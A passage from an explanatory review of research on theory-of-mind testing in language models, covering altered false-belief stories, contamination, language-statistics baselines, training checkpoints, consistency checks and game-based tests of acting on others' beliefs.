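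The new scores cast doubt on the claim about davinci-003. A model that was right on 93% of all versions would solve about 56% of tasks under the new rule, not 20%. The tasks had changed too, so the controls may not account for the whole drop. The comparisons with children are also loose. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) notes that the children's scores come from past studies, so the children had not taken the same test.

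### A transparent bag and other alterations

Within about two weeks of the preprint, the psychologist Tomer Ullman tested how well GPT-3.5's success held up. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details in the popcorn and cat stories so that the character should no longer be mistaken. For each story, he measured the probability the model gave to different completions of two sentences. The first was about what the character believed. The second was about what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loved eating in the popcorn story, and where the person would look for the cat in the other.

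| Alteration | Probability of the wrong belief | Probability of the wrong food or place |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
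| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was in the transparent-bag story, where it preferred popcorn as the food Sam loved and was delighted to find. This was inconsistent with its answer that Sam believed the bag held chocolate. Ullman originally reported an error in the popcorn case too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which was enough to change the model's preferred answer.

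Ullman uses an analogy to argue that failures on eight unusual stories can outweigh dozens of successes. A program that correctly answers 100 small multiplications but fails completely on 213 × 261 has an average of over 99%, yet the failure suggests that it memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. Similarly, someone who understands why Sam is wrong about what is in an opaque bag should see why she is right about a transparent one.

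Ullman had altered only two stories and tested one model. Shapira and colleagues applied his alterations to Kosinski's other stories and produced a set of 183 examples. The title of their paper refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on hints from its owner. In the unexpected-transfer stories, GPT-4 was better than earlier models at the original version but worse at several altered ones:

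| Unexpected-transfer story | GPT-3 (davinci-002) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Object on the containers, not in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories. A model learning to track beliefs should have improved on both the original and the altered stories, while one learning the usual plot might follow it even in stories where it no longer applied. Each percentage comes from a small number of stories, but a drop to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

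Shapira and colleagues also suggest why models might predict that the character is wrong. People rarely write about someone who sees popcorn and correctly believes it is popcorn, so the training text may favour the surprising continuation. Training models to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that Sam cannot read.

### What a failure shows

Shapira and colleagues hold that a model lacks theory of mind in general if it fails even one such task. Bloom and German's point about other abilities suggests a different explanation for a failure. To answer correctly, a model also has to work out that people can see through a transparent bag, that Sam looks at the bag when she reads its label, and that she recognises what is in it. A mistake at any of these steps would produce the wrong answer even if the model could reason about beliefs.

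Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested these steps by adding them to the stories one at a time. They used 14 stories about transparent containers and ran each version 20 times. The model had to choose which of two foods the character loved eating, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Wording of the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
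| The container is transparent | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
| The character reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She also recognises the words on the label | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |

Clearer wording about the material made no difference. GPT-4 improved when the story said that the character had looked at the container, but it became reliable only when the story said that she had recognised the contents. The last two versions show that neither an extra sentence nor a mention of the character's mental state can explain the whole improvement. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% even when the story said that she had recognised the contents.

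Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was not relying only on surface patterns, because their new wording was no closer to Kosinski's original stories than the altered versions GPT-4 had failed. But the successful wording had the character recognise the popcorn, which came close to telling GPT-4 what the character believed. GPT-4 then only had to infer the consequences. Pi and colleagues accept that working out what people know from what they can see is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind.

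Whether GPT-4 failed a test of theory of mind therefore depends partly on what we count as theory of mind. Cronbach and Meehl give a similar example of two psychologists who mean different things by "aggressiveness". Someone who counts only reasoning from given beliefs could say that GPT-4 had the ability but lacked some common sense, while someone who also counts working out those beliefs from what a character sees would say that it lacked part of the ability.

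Results from people further complicate the argument from failure. Strachan and colleagues, who found the faux pas bias in LLaMA2-70B, compared language models with 1,907 people, according to IEEE Spectrum. GPT-4 matched people on the standard false-belief stories and did better on irony. Pi and colleagues report that people were also relatively unsuccessful with transparent containers. This doesn't show that these people lack theory of mind. They may have read carelessly, or assumed that the label would not be mentioned unless it mattered.

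The alteration is therefore less trivial than it looks, and a model's score on it means little without a human score on the same stories. But this defence does not automatically apply to the other alterations. An error is harder to excuse when the model predicts that Sam will trust a false label she wrote herself.

### Contamination and learned templates

A model may also answer correctly because the test items, or close copies of them, were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Keller and Eisenmann report this criticism of Strachan and colleagues' study, which drew on tasks from earlier work that GPT-4 had probably encountered in training. Shapira and colleagues note that outside researchers cannot measure the overlap because the training data for the GPT models are not public. They found that models generally did best on the oldest sets of tasks. Contamination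 could explain this, but so could researchers writing harder tests as models improve.

New stories prevent a model from recalling an answer. For Kosinski's 2024 paper, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote all 40 tasks. But a new story can reuse an old plot. Shapira and colleagues compare two of Kosinski's stories, one about a bottle of beer labeled "wine" and one about a hard drive of audio files labeled "video files". In both, somebody who has never seen the object reads the label. The vocabulary is almost completely different, but a model could solve both by answering with whatever is on the label.

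Altered stories are a better check because a model that follows the template gets the wrong answer. This advantage may not last, since published alterations can also end up in training data. For this reason, Ullman chose not to supply a program for generating more of them. A model trained on every variation could learn to answer the likely questions without learning to reason about beliefs.

Kosinski had argued that if models pass the standard tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman replies that a test can be valid for people but not for machines, because we also consider what kind of process probably produced the answer. We can ignore a recorded message that tells us to have a nice day, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same. Children learn from far less language than models do, so a child who passes is less likely to be relying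 on thousands of similar stories.

On Ullman's view, even a perfect score on every altered story would not settle whether a model reasons about false beliefs. Representationalists would agree, but a follower of Dennett would not.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the failures Ullman found in 2023 no longer appear in tests of newer reasoning models, but two still do. The best evidence comes from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026). Because Ullman's own stories might have been in the training data, they wrote a new story for each of his alterations, replacing the popcorn with children's toys in a shoe box and the cat with a flower. They gave full credit for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half credit if the reasoning was nearly correct or the model corrected itself when asked to explain.

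Every model passed the standard Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on the second-order versions. The table gives average scores on the altered stories, out of 1. The first column covers the four alterations Ullman made to the popcorn story. In the new version of one alteration, a driver who cannot read looks at a road sign.

| Model | Altered contents stories | Phone call about the move | Transparent containers for the flower | Flower on the containers |
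|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Claude without reasoning | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

These reasoning models had little trouble with the transparent box of toys, which corresponds to the transparent bag of 2023, but they still failed when the flower was in transparent containers or on top of closed ones. When the flower was on top of a closed container, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that the character, Adu, would look where he had left the flower. Claude did not mention that the flower was in plain view, and its answer is the kind of mistake a learned template would produce.

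The wording of the stories may explain some of the wrong answers. Adu enters the room not knowing what happened while he was away, and nothing in the story indicates that he looks around, so a reader could reasonably answer with what he believes as he walks in. In Ullman's version of the "on" story, John looked around the room, so the new version is a weaker test. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the stories require picturing the scene, which people do without noticing. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) similarly warns that the physical staging of traditional false-belief tasks can add difficulties unrelated to inferring beliefs, and uses the popcorn story instead. De Haan and colleagues report no results from people on their altered stories, and each alteration appears in only one story.

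They attribute the improvement since 2023 partly to more powerful models and partly to reasoning, which they think helps a model find the right answer more reliably without giving it a new ability. When Claude, running without reasoning, answered that Jake would believe the label he had written himself, they asked it why, and it corrected itself. But it began by agreeing that they were right to question the answer, so the question may have been a hint that something was wrong.

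Reasoning can also make a model too ready to see a false belief. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025, from a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories with both true and false beliefs:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

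o1-preview and o3-mini had near-perfect scores on the false-belief questions, but on the true-belief questions they often attributed a mistake to a character who had made none. GPT-4o had the opposite tendency. These models are older than GPT-5, but their results show why a near-perfect false-belief score still needs matched controls.

Good reading comprehension does not guarantee good performance on such questions either. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) compared successive models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The models got better at understanding the text, but their theory of mind did not improve as much. Training after the initial stage improved comprehension but tended to lower accuracy on the harder theory-of-mind tasks.

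*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, covers much more than false belief. It gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, across 46 types of task. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while the best models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, exceeded 80%. On tasks taken from earlier benchmarks, average accuracy was close to 100% for most questions, so these tasks can no longer separate the best models. Accuracy was about 15% lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones.

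GPT-5.1 generated many of the questions it later answered, which might have favoured it. However, people checked the questions, and an open model, Qwen3-235B, did about as well. Tong and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning first, so the scores may understate what reasoning models can do. The models only had to make predictions or judgements about characters, so the scores do not measure whether a model can act on what others believe.

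The models did worst on questions about perception, such as what a scene looks like from another person's position. Their median accuracy on these was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This fits their trouble with transparent containers and with a flower in plain view, where the answer also depends on what someone else can see.

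## What produces the answers to false-belief questions

A model could give the right answer about Sally without working it out as a person would. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models largely because they mean different things by it. Some ask whether a model's answers match people's, and others whether the model reaches those answers by the same computation.

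Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test. Researchers put a red dot on an animal's forehead and show the animal a mirror. If the animal touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot, and the robot would pass the test without recognising itself.

People who say that a model has theory of mind may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that its answers match those of humans. A stronger claim is that it also uses the same computation as people. The strongest adds that this computation is a theory, meaning a general account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, which can also be used to infer beliefs and desires from actions. Psychologists disagree about whether people use such a theory. We may instead imagine what we would do in the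 other person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a mental state.

Hu and colleagues favour testing the computation behind a model's answers, because theory of mind supports too many behaviours to test them all. A model can also answer correctly without reasoning about a character's beliefs. It might say that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen, where she left it, only because forks are usually in kitchens.

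### A baseline from the statistics of language

One way to study the computation is to test how much of the human pattern a system could learn just by predicting text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It reused passages from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which were written to compare people with GPT-3.

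In one of the 12 stories, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back and wants to put out the wine, and the model has to complete a sentence about him. Each story has 16 versions, which makes 192 passages. The versions combine four choices:

- David either sees Marta move the wine or is away at the time.
- The last sentence begins either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".
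- The text mentions either the garage or the fridge first.
- The text mentions either the garage or the fridge last.

A model that always picked the most likely place for wine, or the last place mentioned in the text, would be right only half the time.

Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two locations:

$$\text{log odds}=\ln p(\text{original location})-\ln p(\text{new location})$$

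Suppose David is away when someone moves an object from the garage to the fridge, and a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10 as the place where he thinks it is. The log odds are ln 0.30 − ln 0.10, or 1.10. They are positive because the model gives "garage" the higher probability, which is correct. If David watches the move, the correct answer is "fridge", so the log odds should be negative. Suppose the model now gives "garage" 0.20 and "fridge" 0.16. The log odds fall to 0.22, so the model still gives the wrong answer, but the change in what David saw has shifted its probabilities in the right direction.

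To detect such shifts, Trott and colleagues fitted a regression for each model that predicted its log odds from all four choices. They then checked whether the regression fitted worse without the character's knowledge. After a correction for running so many tests, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew. Accuracy was more modest:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing between the two locations | 50% |
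| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% |
| Best model, OLMo 2 13B | 74.5% |
| People | 82.7% |

Measured human accuracy depends on which participants are counted. In 2022, Trott and colleagues had 1,156 people read one passage each, and kept 613 of them. Most of the others had failed a check that asked where the object was at the start and at the end. With nobody excluded, human accuracy was 55.8%, partly because 23% of the answers named neither location, an option the models did not have. Among answers that named one of the two locations, 73.1% were correct, slightly below the best model's accuracy.

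The researchers had good reasons for the exclusions. They had registered them in advance, and three-quarters of the wrong answers to the checks named neither location, which suggests that people were not paying attention. But the 82.7% figure covers only people who had followed the story, while the models' average includes some models that may not have.

Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities could account for the human answers. They predicted each person's answer from a model's log odds for the same passage, the wording, and the order of the locations. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction for all 41 models, so no model's log odds captured the full influence of the character's knowledge on people's answers. Even the model closest to people accounted for only 26% of the variation in human answers between passages.

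Larger models tended to be more accurate, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But the best model in the main sample had 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as the largest. Trott and colleagues also ran seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, and the best of these reached 73.4% accuracy.

These models are small compared with frontier systems, which the study did not test. The study also measured next-word probabilities, so the models could not write out their reasoning before answering. The results are therefore a baseline for what text prediction can produce in models of this size. We cannot infer from them how well the strongest current systems would do.

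### "Thinks" and "looks"

People and models were both more likely to name the original location when the last sentence said what the character "thinks" than when it said the character went to get the object or looked for it. "Thinks" multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2.8 in people and about 2.9 in the median model. The human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models.

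This is probably because speakers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or false. If the wine is in the fridge and David is aware of it, we would more naturally say he knows it is there. A system could learn this association from text alone. By contrast, what the character had seen affected people considerably more than it affected any of the models. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics could in principle account for the average human response to "thinks", but not to the character's knowledge.

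Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 open-weight models. They found that the word "thinks" raised accuracy when the character was mistaken and lowered it when the character was right. Larger models did better on the false-belief passages but worse on the true-belief ones. Contamination is unlikely to explain the results on the OLMo models, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched those models' training data and did not find the passages.

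A test with only false beliefs that always asked what the character "thinks" would therefore exaggerate the progress of larger models. A bias towards the original location cancels out across the full set of passages, so it cannot by itself explain why overall accuracy increased with size.

Further training for reasoning strengthened the effect of "thinks". This may help explain why, in the results that de Haan and colleagues reprinted, o1-preview and o3-mini so often attributed mistakes to characters who had made none. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also altered a model's activations along a direction associated with "think", and concluded that this direction helps cause the model's answers. They do not take this to rule out theory of mind, since a model could reason about beliefs and still be influenced by a word, as people are.

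### What models learn first

To work out that David is wrong about the wine, a person has to keep track of where it is and who moved it. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) examines whether language models learn to track these facts before they learn to answer questions about beliefs. The study used checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers save at intervals during training. The checkpoints came from three OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 12 billion.

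The Pythia models, which had trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance on the false-belief passages whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model did no better, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, late in the main stage of training. A model therefore seems to need both size and a lot of training text to improve. Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of the amount of training text across their 41 models, but they did not test whether the amount matters more for larger models.

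To measure how well the models tracked the situation, Rivière and colleagues added sentences about the facts of each story. The model had to say where the object was at the start and at the end, who put it in the first location and who moved it to the second. In OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on both locations and on who moved the object generally rose earlier than false-belief accuracy and reached a higher level.

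We would expect this order if reasoning about beliefs builds on tracking the situation. But the factual questions are also easier, so a model might learn to answer them first even if the two abilities were unrelated.

Other answers are harder to reconcile with a single picture of the story. OLMo 2 13B could not reliably name the person who had first put the object away, and tended to name the person who had moved it. Rivière and colleagues also asked about the beliefs of the person who moved the object. Marta moved the wine, so she knows it is in the fridge whether or not David saw the move. But when the sentence began "Marta thinks", the model favoured the original location, and did so more strongly when David had missed the move. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake when Ullman asked about the person who moved the cat.

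The average results for OLMo 2 13B over the main stage of training show how strongly the wording affected its answers. This table converts its accuracy into how often it preferred the original location:

| Last sentence | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Difference due to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thinks" | 67.5% | 49.7% | 17.8 points |
| "Goes to get" | 29.5% | 21.9% | 7.6 points |
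| Difference due to wording | 38.0 points | 27.8 points | |

A model that reasoned only from what the character had seen would have 100% in the first column, 0% in the second and no difference due to wording. The averages include early checkpoints, so they do not describe the finished model. Later training to follow instructions improved the model's answers about mistaken characters when the sentence did not contain "thinks", but hardly changed its accuracy when the sentence contained that word.

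Rivière and colleagues conclude that larger models with enough training build partly coherent representations of a situation, and in a plausible order. They add that the inconsistencies could point to "a collection of overlapping sensitivities" rather than a single ability to reason about minds.

### Whether inferences follow from predictions

If a model has a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, its explanations of actions should follow from its predictions of them, even if both seem wrong to us. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this consistency in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), which extends their shorter paper, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (2025).

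In their scenario, John stands next to a closed box, fifty steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o receives the actual contents, John's beliefs about them and his tastes, then predicts which container he will choose. The researchers tried all 243 combinations and compared the predictions with a set of rules for rational choice. Under these rules, John walks to the basket only if he believes that it holds fruit he likes and that the box does not.

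Muchovej and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with the rules in 87.24% of cases, only slightly more than the 85% that a model would reach by always answering "box". But the reported percentages imply that GPT-4o chose the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where that was the answer under the rules, and in 29 others.

The researchers then moved the scenario to a film festival. A film starting in 5 minutes replaced the box, one starting in 90 minutes replaced the basket, and action and romance replaced the fruit. The logic was the same, but agreement with the rules fell to 60.08%. Between the two scenarios, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only 0.48, its inferences about beliefs at 0.78, and its inferences about desires at 0.18. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks an abstract theory that applies across topics.

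A simpler explanation for the drop in agreement is that GPT-4o may not have treated the wait as much of a drawback. Judging from the percentages, GPT-4o chose the later film in all 36 cases where the rules did too, but also in 97 where the rules favoured the earlier one. Muchovej and colleagues suspect that the change from distance to time mattered. The 2025 prompts also asked which screening Alex "should" go to, rather than which container John "would" take fruit from, and "should" sounds more like a request for advice.

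To test consistency within one scenario, the researchers used Bayes' rule to turn GPT-4o's predictions into the inferences that ought to follow from them. Suppose John believes that the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and he walks to the basket. For simplicity, consider only two hypotheses, that he likes only apples or that he likes both fruits. If d is a hypothesis about his desires and a is his action, then

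$$P(d\mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid d)\,P(d)}{\sum_{d'}P(a\mid d')\,P(d')}$$

Suppose a model gives John a 0.9 probability of walking to the basket if he likes only apples, and 0.2 if he likes both. If the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand and John walks to the basket, the probability that he likes only apples is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. The researchers ask the model directly what John likes and compare its answer with this figure.

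A model with strange expectations can still pass if its answers are consistent with each other. If it had predicted 0.2 and 0.9 instead, the consistent inference would be about 0.18, even though people would consider both the predictions and the inference wrong.

The calculation also depends on the probabilities the model assigns before it is told what John did. If it gave "likes only apples" a prior probability of 0.1, the consistent answer would be 0.33 rather than 0.82, and a researcher who assumed equal priors would wrongly judge 0.33 inconsistent. Muchovej and colleagues therefore added a looser check that does not require Bayes' rule. They fed each inferred belief or desire back into GPT-4o's predictions to see whether it would lead to the action John had taken.

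| What GPT-4o inferred | Correlation with Bayes' rule, films | Passed looser check, fruit | Passed looser check, films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.03 | 77.55% | 81.13% |
| Desires | 0.57 | 57.60% | 83.45% |
| Both together | 0.13 | 55.56% | 88.89% |

In the fruit scenario, GPT-4o's inferences did not correlate positively with those from Bayes' rule. Muchovej and colleagues had expected nearly perfect scores on both tests, and they concluded that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated. That conclusion is too strong for the film scenario, where the correlation for desires was moderate and most inferences passed the looser check. The 2025 paper described these same pass rates as "striking agreement". But an inference can easily pass that check by luck, because there are only two possible actions and many mental states lead to each. The results are good evidence against one fully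 consistent theory, but they don't rule out partial consistency.

These results also come from a single model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method needs the probabilities of a model's next words, which not every developer provides. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules, not with people's answers to the same questions, so we do not know how closely people would follow those rules. If people often rely on imagination or visible cues instead of a theory, their inferences might not follow neatly from their predictions either.

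Tests like these become more useful as accuracy approaches 100%, as it already has on the standard Sally-Anne stories. Researchers can use the 41-model study as a baseline to check whether a newer model responds to a character's knowledge more strongly than models that only predict text. Checkpoints show the order in which abilities develop during training, and a model that answered belief questions before it could locate the object would probably be using a shortcut. Muchovej and colleagues' method also tests internal consistency, which a model could lack even if it answered every false-belief question correctly.

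## Acting on what others believe: game-based tests

Someone who expects David to look for the wine in the garage can act on that expectation, for example by telling him it is in the fridge. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that we can't take this link between prediction and action for granted in language models, as we do with people. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own actions to that agent. In their view, most benchmarks measure only the literal kind, and doing well at one kind does not imply doing well at the other. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates this to a wider "knowing-doing gap" in language models.

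### A partner who always plays rock

Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. If the partner always plays rock, the model should soon notice and play paper for the rest of the game. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured functional theory of mind by regret, which is how far the model falls short of the best possible play:

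$$\text{regret per round}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

Here T is the number of rounds, r is the model's reward in round t, and r* is the reward for the best reply. A model that plays all three moves equally often averages 0 points per round, while the best reply earns 1, so the model's regret is 1.

The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's moves, and calculated the regret it would have had by always playing the best reply to its own predictions. For comparison, they ran a simple program that predicts the partner's moves by counting earlier ones.

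| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

LLaMA-2 70B predicted its partner's moves almost every time but played little better than at random. DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, a reasoning model, played almost perfectly despite predicting badly. It did much worse against a partner whose moves depended on the model's.

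The models in the first two rows date from 2023, and the gap was already smaller in LLaMA-3 70B. But that model had a regret of 0.24 even when the prompt included the partner's next move, so part of its difficulty was in choosing a reply, not only in making or remembering a prediction.

The high prediction scores are also weaker evidence of theory of mind than they look. Predicting that "rock" will follow a long run of "rock" is ordinary text prediction, and Mixtral's accuracy fell to 59.6% when the researchers posed the same task as a question. The counting program scored highest without attributing beliefs to anyone. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what an agent can do, not by whether it has an internal model of its partner.

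Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, found a similar weakness in a test where beliefs did matter. In one of their simulated conversations, a speaker asks "Can you open the window?" without knowing the handle is broken. GPT-4o-mini had to choose what the listener would do, and it often chose actions that did not fit what the two characters believed. The model also had to recognise an indirect request, so some of its mistakes may have come from misunderstanding the language.

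### Ask, tell or pass

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, designed a game in which a player has to act on who knows what. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as their opponents. The players start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. They put objects in the containers, move them around, and come and go. Nobody can see inside a container, but everyone in the room knows what happens in the room. A player outside knows only who enters and leaves.

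At the end of each scenario, the game announces which player must name the contents of a particular container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before that player answers, the model can ask another player what is in a container, tell another player, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing. Players are allowed to lie.

In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B must then say what is in the bag. B still thinks it is the apple, so the team will score nothing if the model passes. If the model tells B about the ball, B will answer correctly and the team will gain 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. If B had stayed, B would have known the answer, so passing would have earned a full point and telling B would have earned only half a point.

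In a self-knowledge scenario, C puts an apple in the box, and the model then leaves the room while the others stay. The model will later have to name what is in the box. An opponent could have swapped the apple while the model was away. B was in the room the whole time, so the correct action is to ask B, which again leaves the team with half a point.

Ackerman used four conditions, each of which requires the model to tell two situations apart:

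| Condition | When the model should act | When it should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | The model must answer but left while others stayed: ask the teammate | The model must answer and was there throughout |
| Teammate Knowledge | The teammate must answer, but left before the contents changed: tell the teammate | The teammate must answer and was there throughout |
| True vs False Belief | The teammate left and is now wrong: tell the teammate | The teammate left but is still right |
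| Teammate vs Opponent | The model or its teammate must answer and lacks information the other has: ask or tell | An opponent must answer (lying also counts as correct) |

In each condition, a model that always makes the same choice scores 50%. Ackerman also searched about 4.6 trillion tokens of public training text for distinctive phrases from the game and found few or none, so the models had probably not seen the game before.

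### Results without a reasoning trace

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, running each of 26 scenarios ten times with different objects and containers. Ten people played each scenario once and did well in all four conditions. They came from online groups interested in AI alignment, and Ackerman used their results only to show that the game is clear and playable.

Some models had to give their action immediately, without a reasoning trace. Ackerman reports that those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance in any condition. The most recent ones reached human level at modelling other players, but none was notably above chance at recognising its own ignorance. Results for some of the models that Ackerman retested are less clear-cut:

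| Model, without a trace | Teammate Knowledge | True vs False Belief | Self Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 98.3% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.3% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 63.3% | 62.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are older than GPT-5, yet both scored well above chance on Teammate Knowledge. They may have done so by telling B the answer whenever B had left the room, without considering what B believed. That rule would score 100% on Teammate Knowledge but only 50% on True vs False Belief, where B has always left. Most of these models come fairly close to that pattern, and Ackerman found that models without a reasoning trace tend to tell their teammate things the teammate already knows. GPT-5.2-chat's 98.3% on True vs False Belief is therefore much better evidence of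 belief tracking than any score on Teammate Knowledge.

The load experiments give further evidence. Ackerman lengthened some scenarios with irrelevant events, without adding changes in what players knew or believed. In others, he added such changes but kept the number of events the same. For example, an object might move while B is away, making B's belief false, and then move back, making it true again.

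Extra events had small and inconsistent effects on models without a reasoning trace, while extra belief changes made them less accurate at modelling others. If the only problem were that long descriptions confused the models, the extra events should have lowered their accuracy too. The results suggest that the successful models keep track of what players know and believe, and that each update makes the task harder.

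### Other explanations for the self-knowledge failure

A score of exactly 50% on Self Knowledge is what a model would get by passing every time. Ackerman's explanation is that the models fail to see themselves as players who can miss things like anyone else. But a model could also pass because it is reluctant to pay for information. Let q be the probability that the apple is still in the box. Asking B earns 0.5 points if B tells the truth, and passing earns q points on average, so asking is better only if

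$$1-0.5>q,\quad\text{or}\quad q<0.5$$

The rules do not specify how often players move things. A model that estimates that the apple probably hasn't moved should pass, even without certainty. In one reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1 worked through this trade-off and chose to save the half point.

Ackerman ran two control experiments that help test this explanation. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, but kept the same rules and costs. The other kept the story, but the model only had to say whether it knew for certain what was in the container, or whether B did.

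| Average, without a trace | Original game | With a list of who knows what | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Teammate Knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |

The half-point penalty for asking does not seem to be the main problem. With the list, six of the seven models chose correctly every time, even though the penalty still applied. Answering the yes-or-no question carried no penalty, but the models still did poorly when it was about themselves.

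A different explanation that fits both controls is that the models may read the scenario as a story, even though the game's rules warn that players outside the room will not hear about objects moving. In most stories, nothing has happened unless the text says so. In another trace, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that a brick, the equivalent of the apple, must still be in place because the scenario mentioned no change. The list would have corrected this assumption, since it included the reminder that "things can happen while you are out of the room". The models may therefore be able to represent their own ignorance but fail to recognise when they need to.

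Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the penalty for asking, or by stating how often opponents swap objects. If models still passed when a swap was likely and asking carried no penalty, neither reluctance nor a reading habit would be a good explanation.

By contrast, the seven weakest models that Ackerman retested seem to have had trouble turning correct answers into the right actions, which is the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe. They answered the yes-or-no question about themselves correctly 73.8% of the time, better than the stronger models, but scored only 39.3% in the game. The list did not reliably help them.

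### What a reasoning trace adds

When models could write before acting, the best of them were nearly perfect in all four conditions, including Self Knowledge. In one example, C put an apple in the box and GPT-5 then left. GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to act immediately, but when it could write first, it worked out that the remaining players could have moved the apple, so it asked B.

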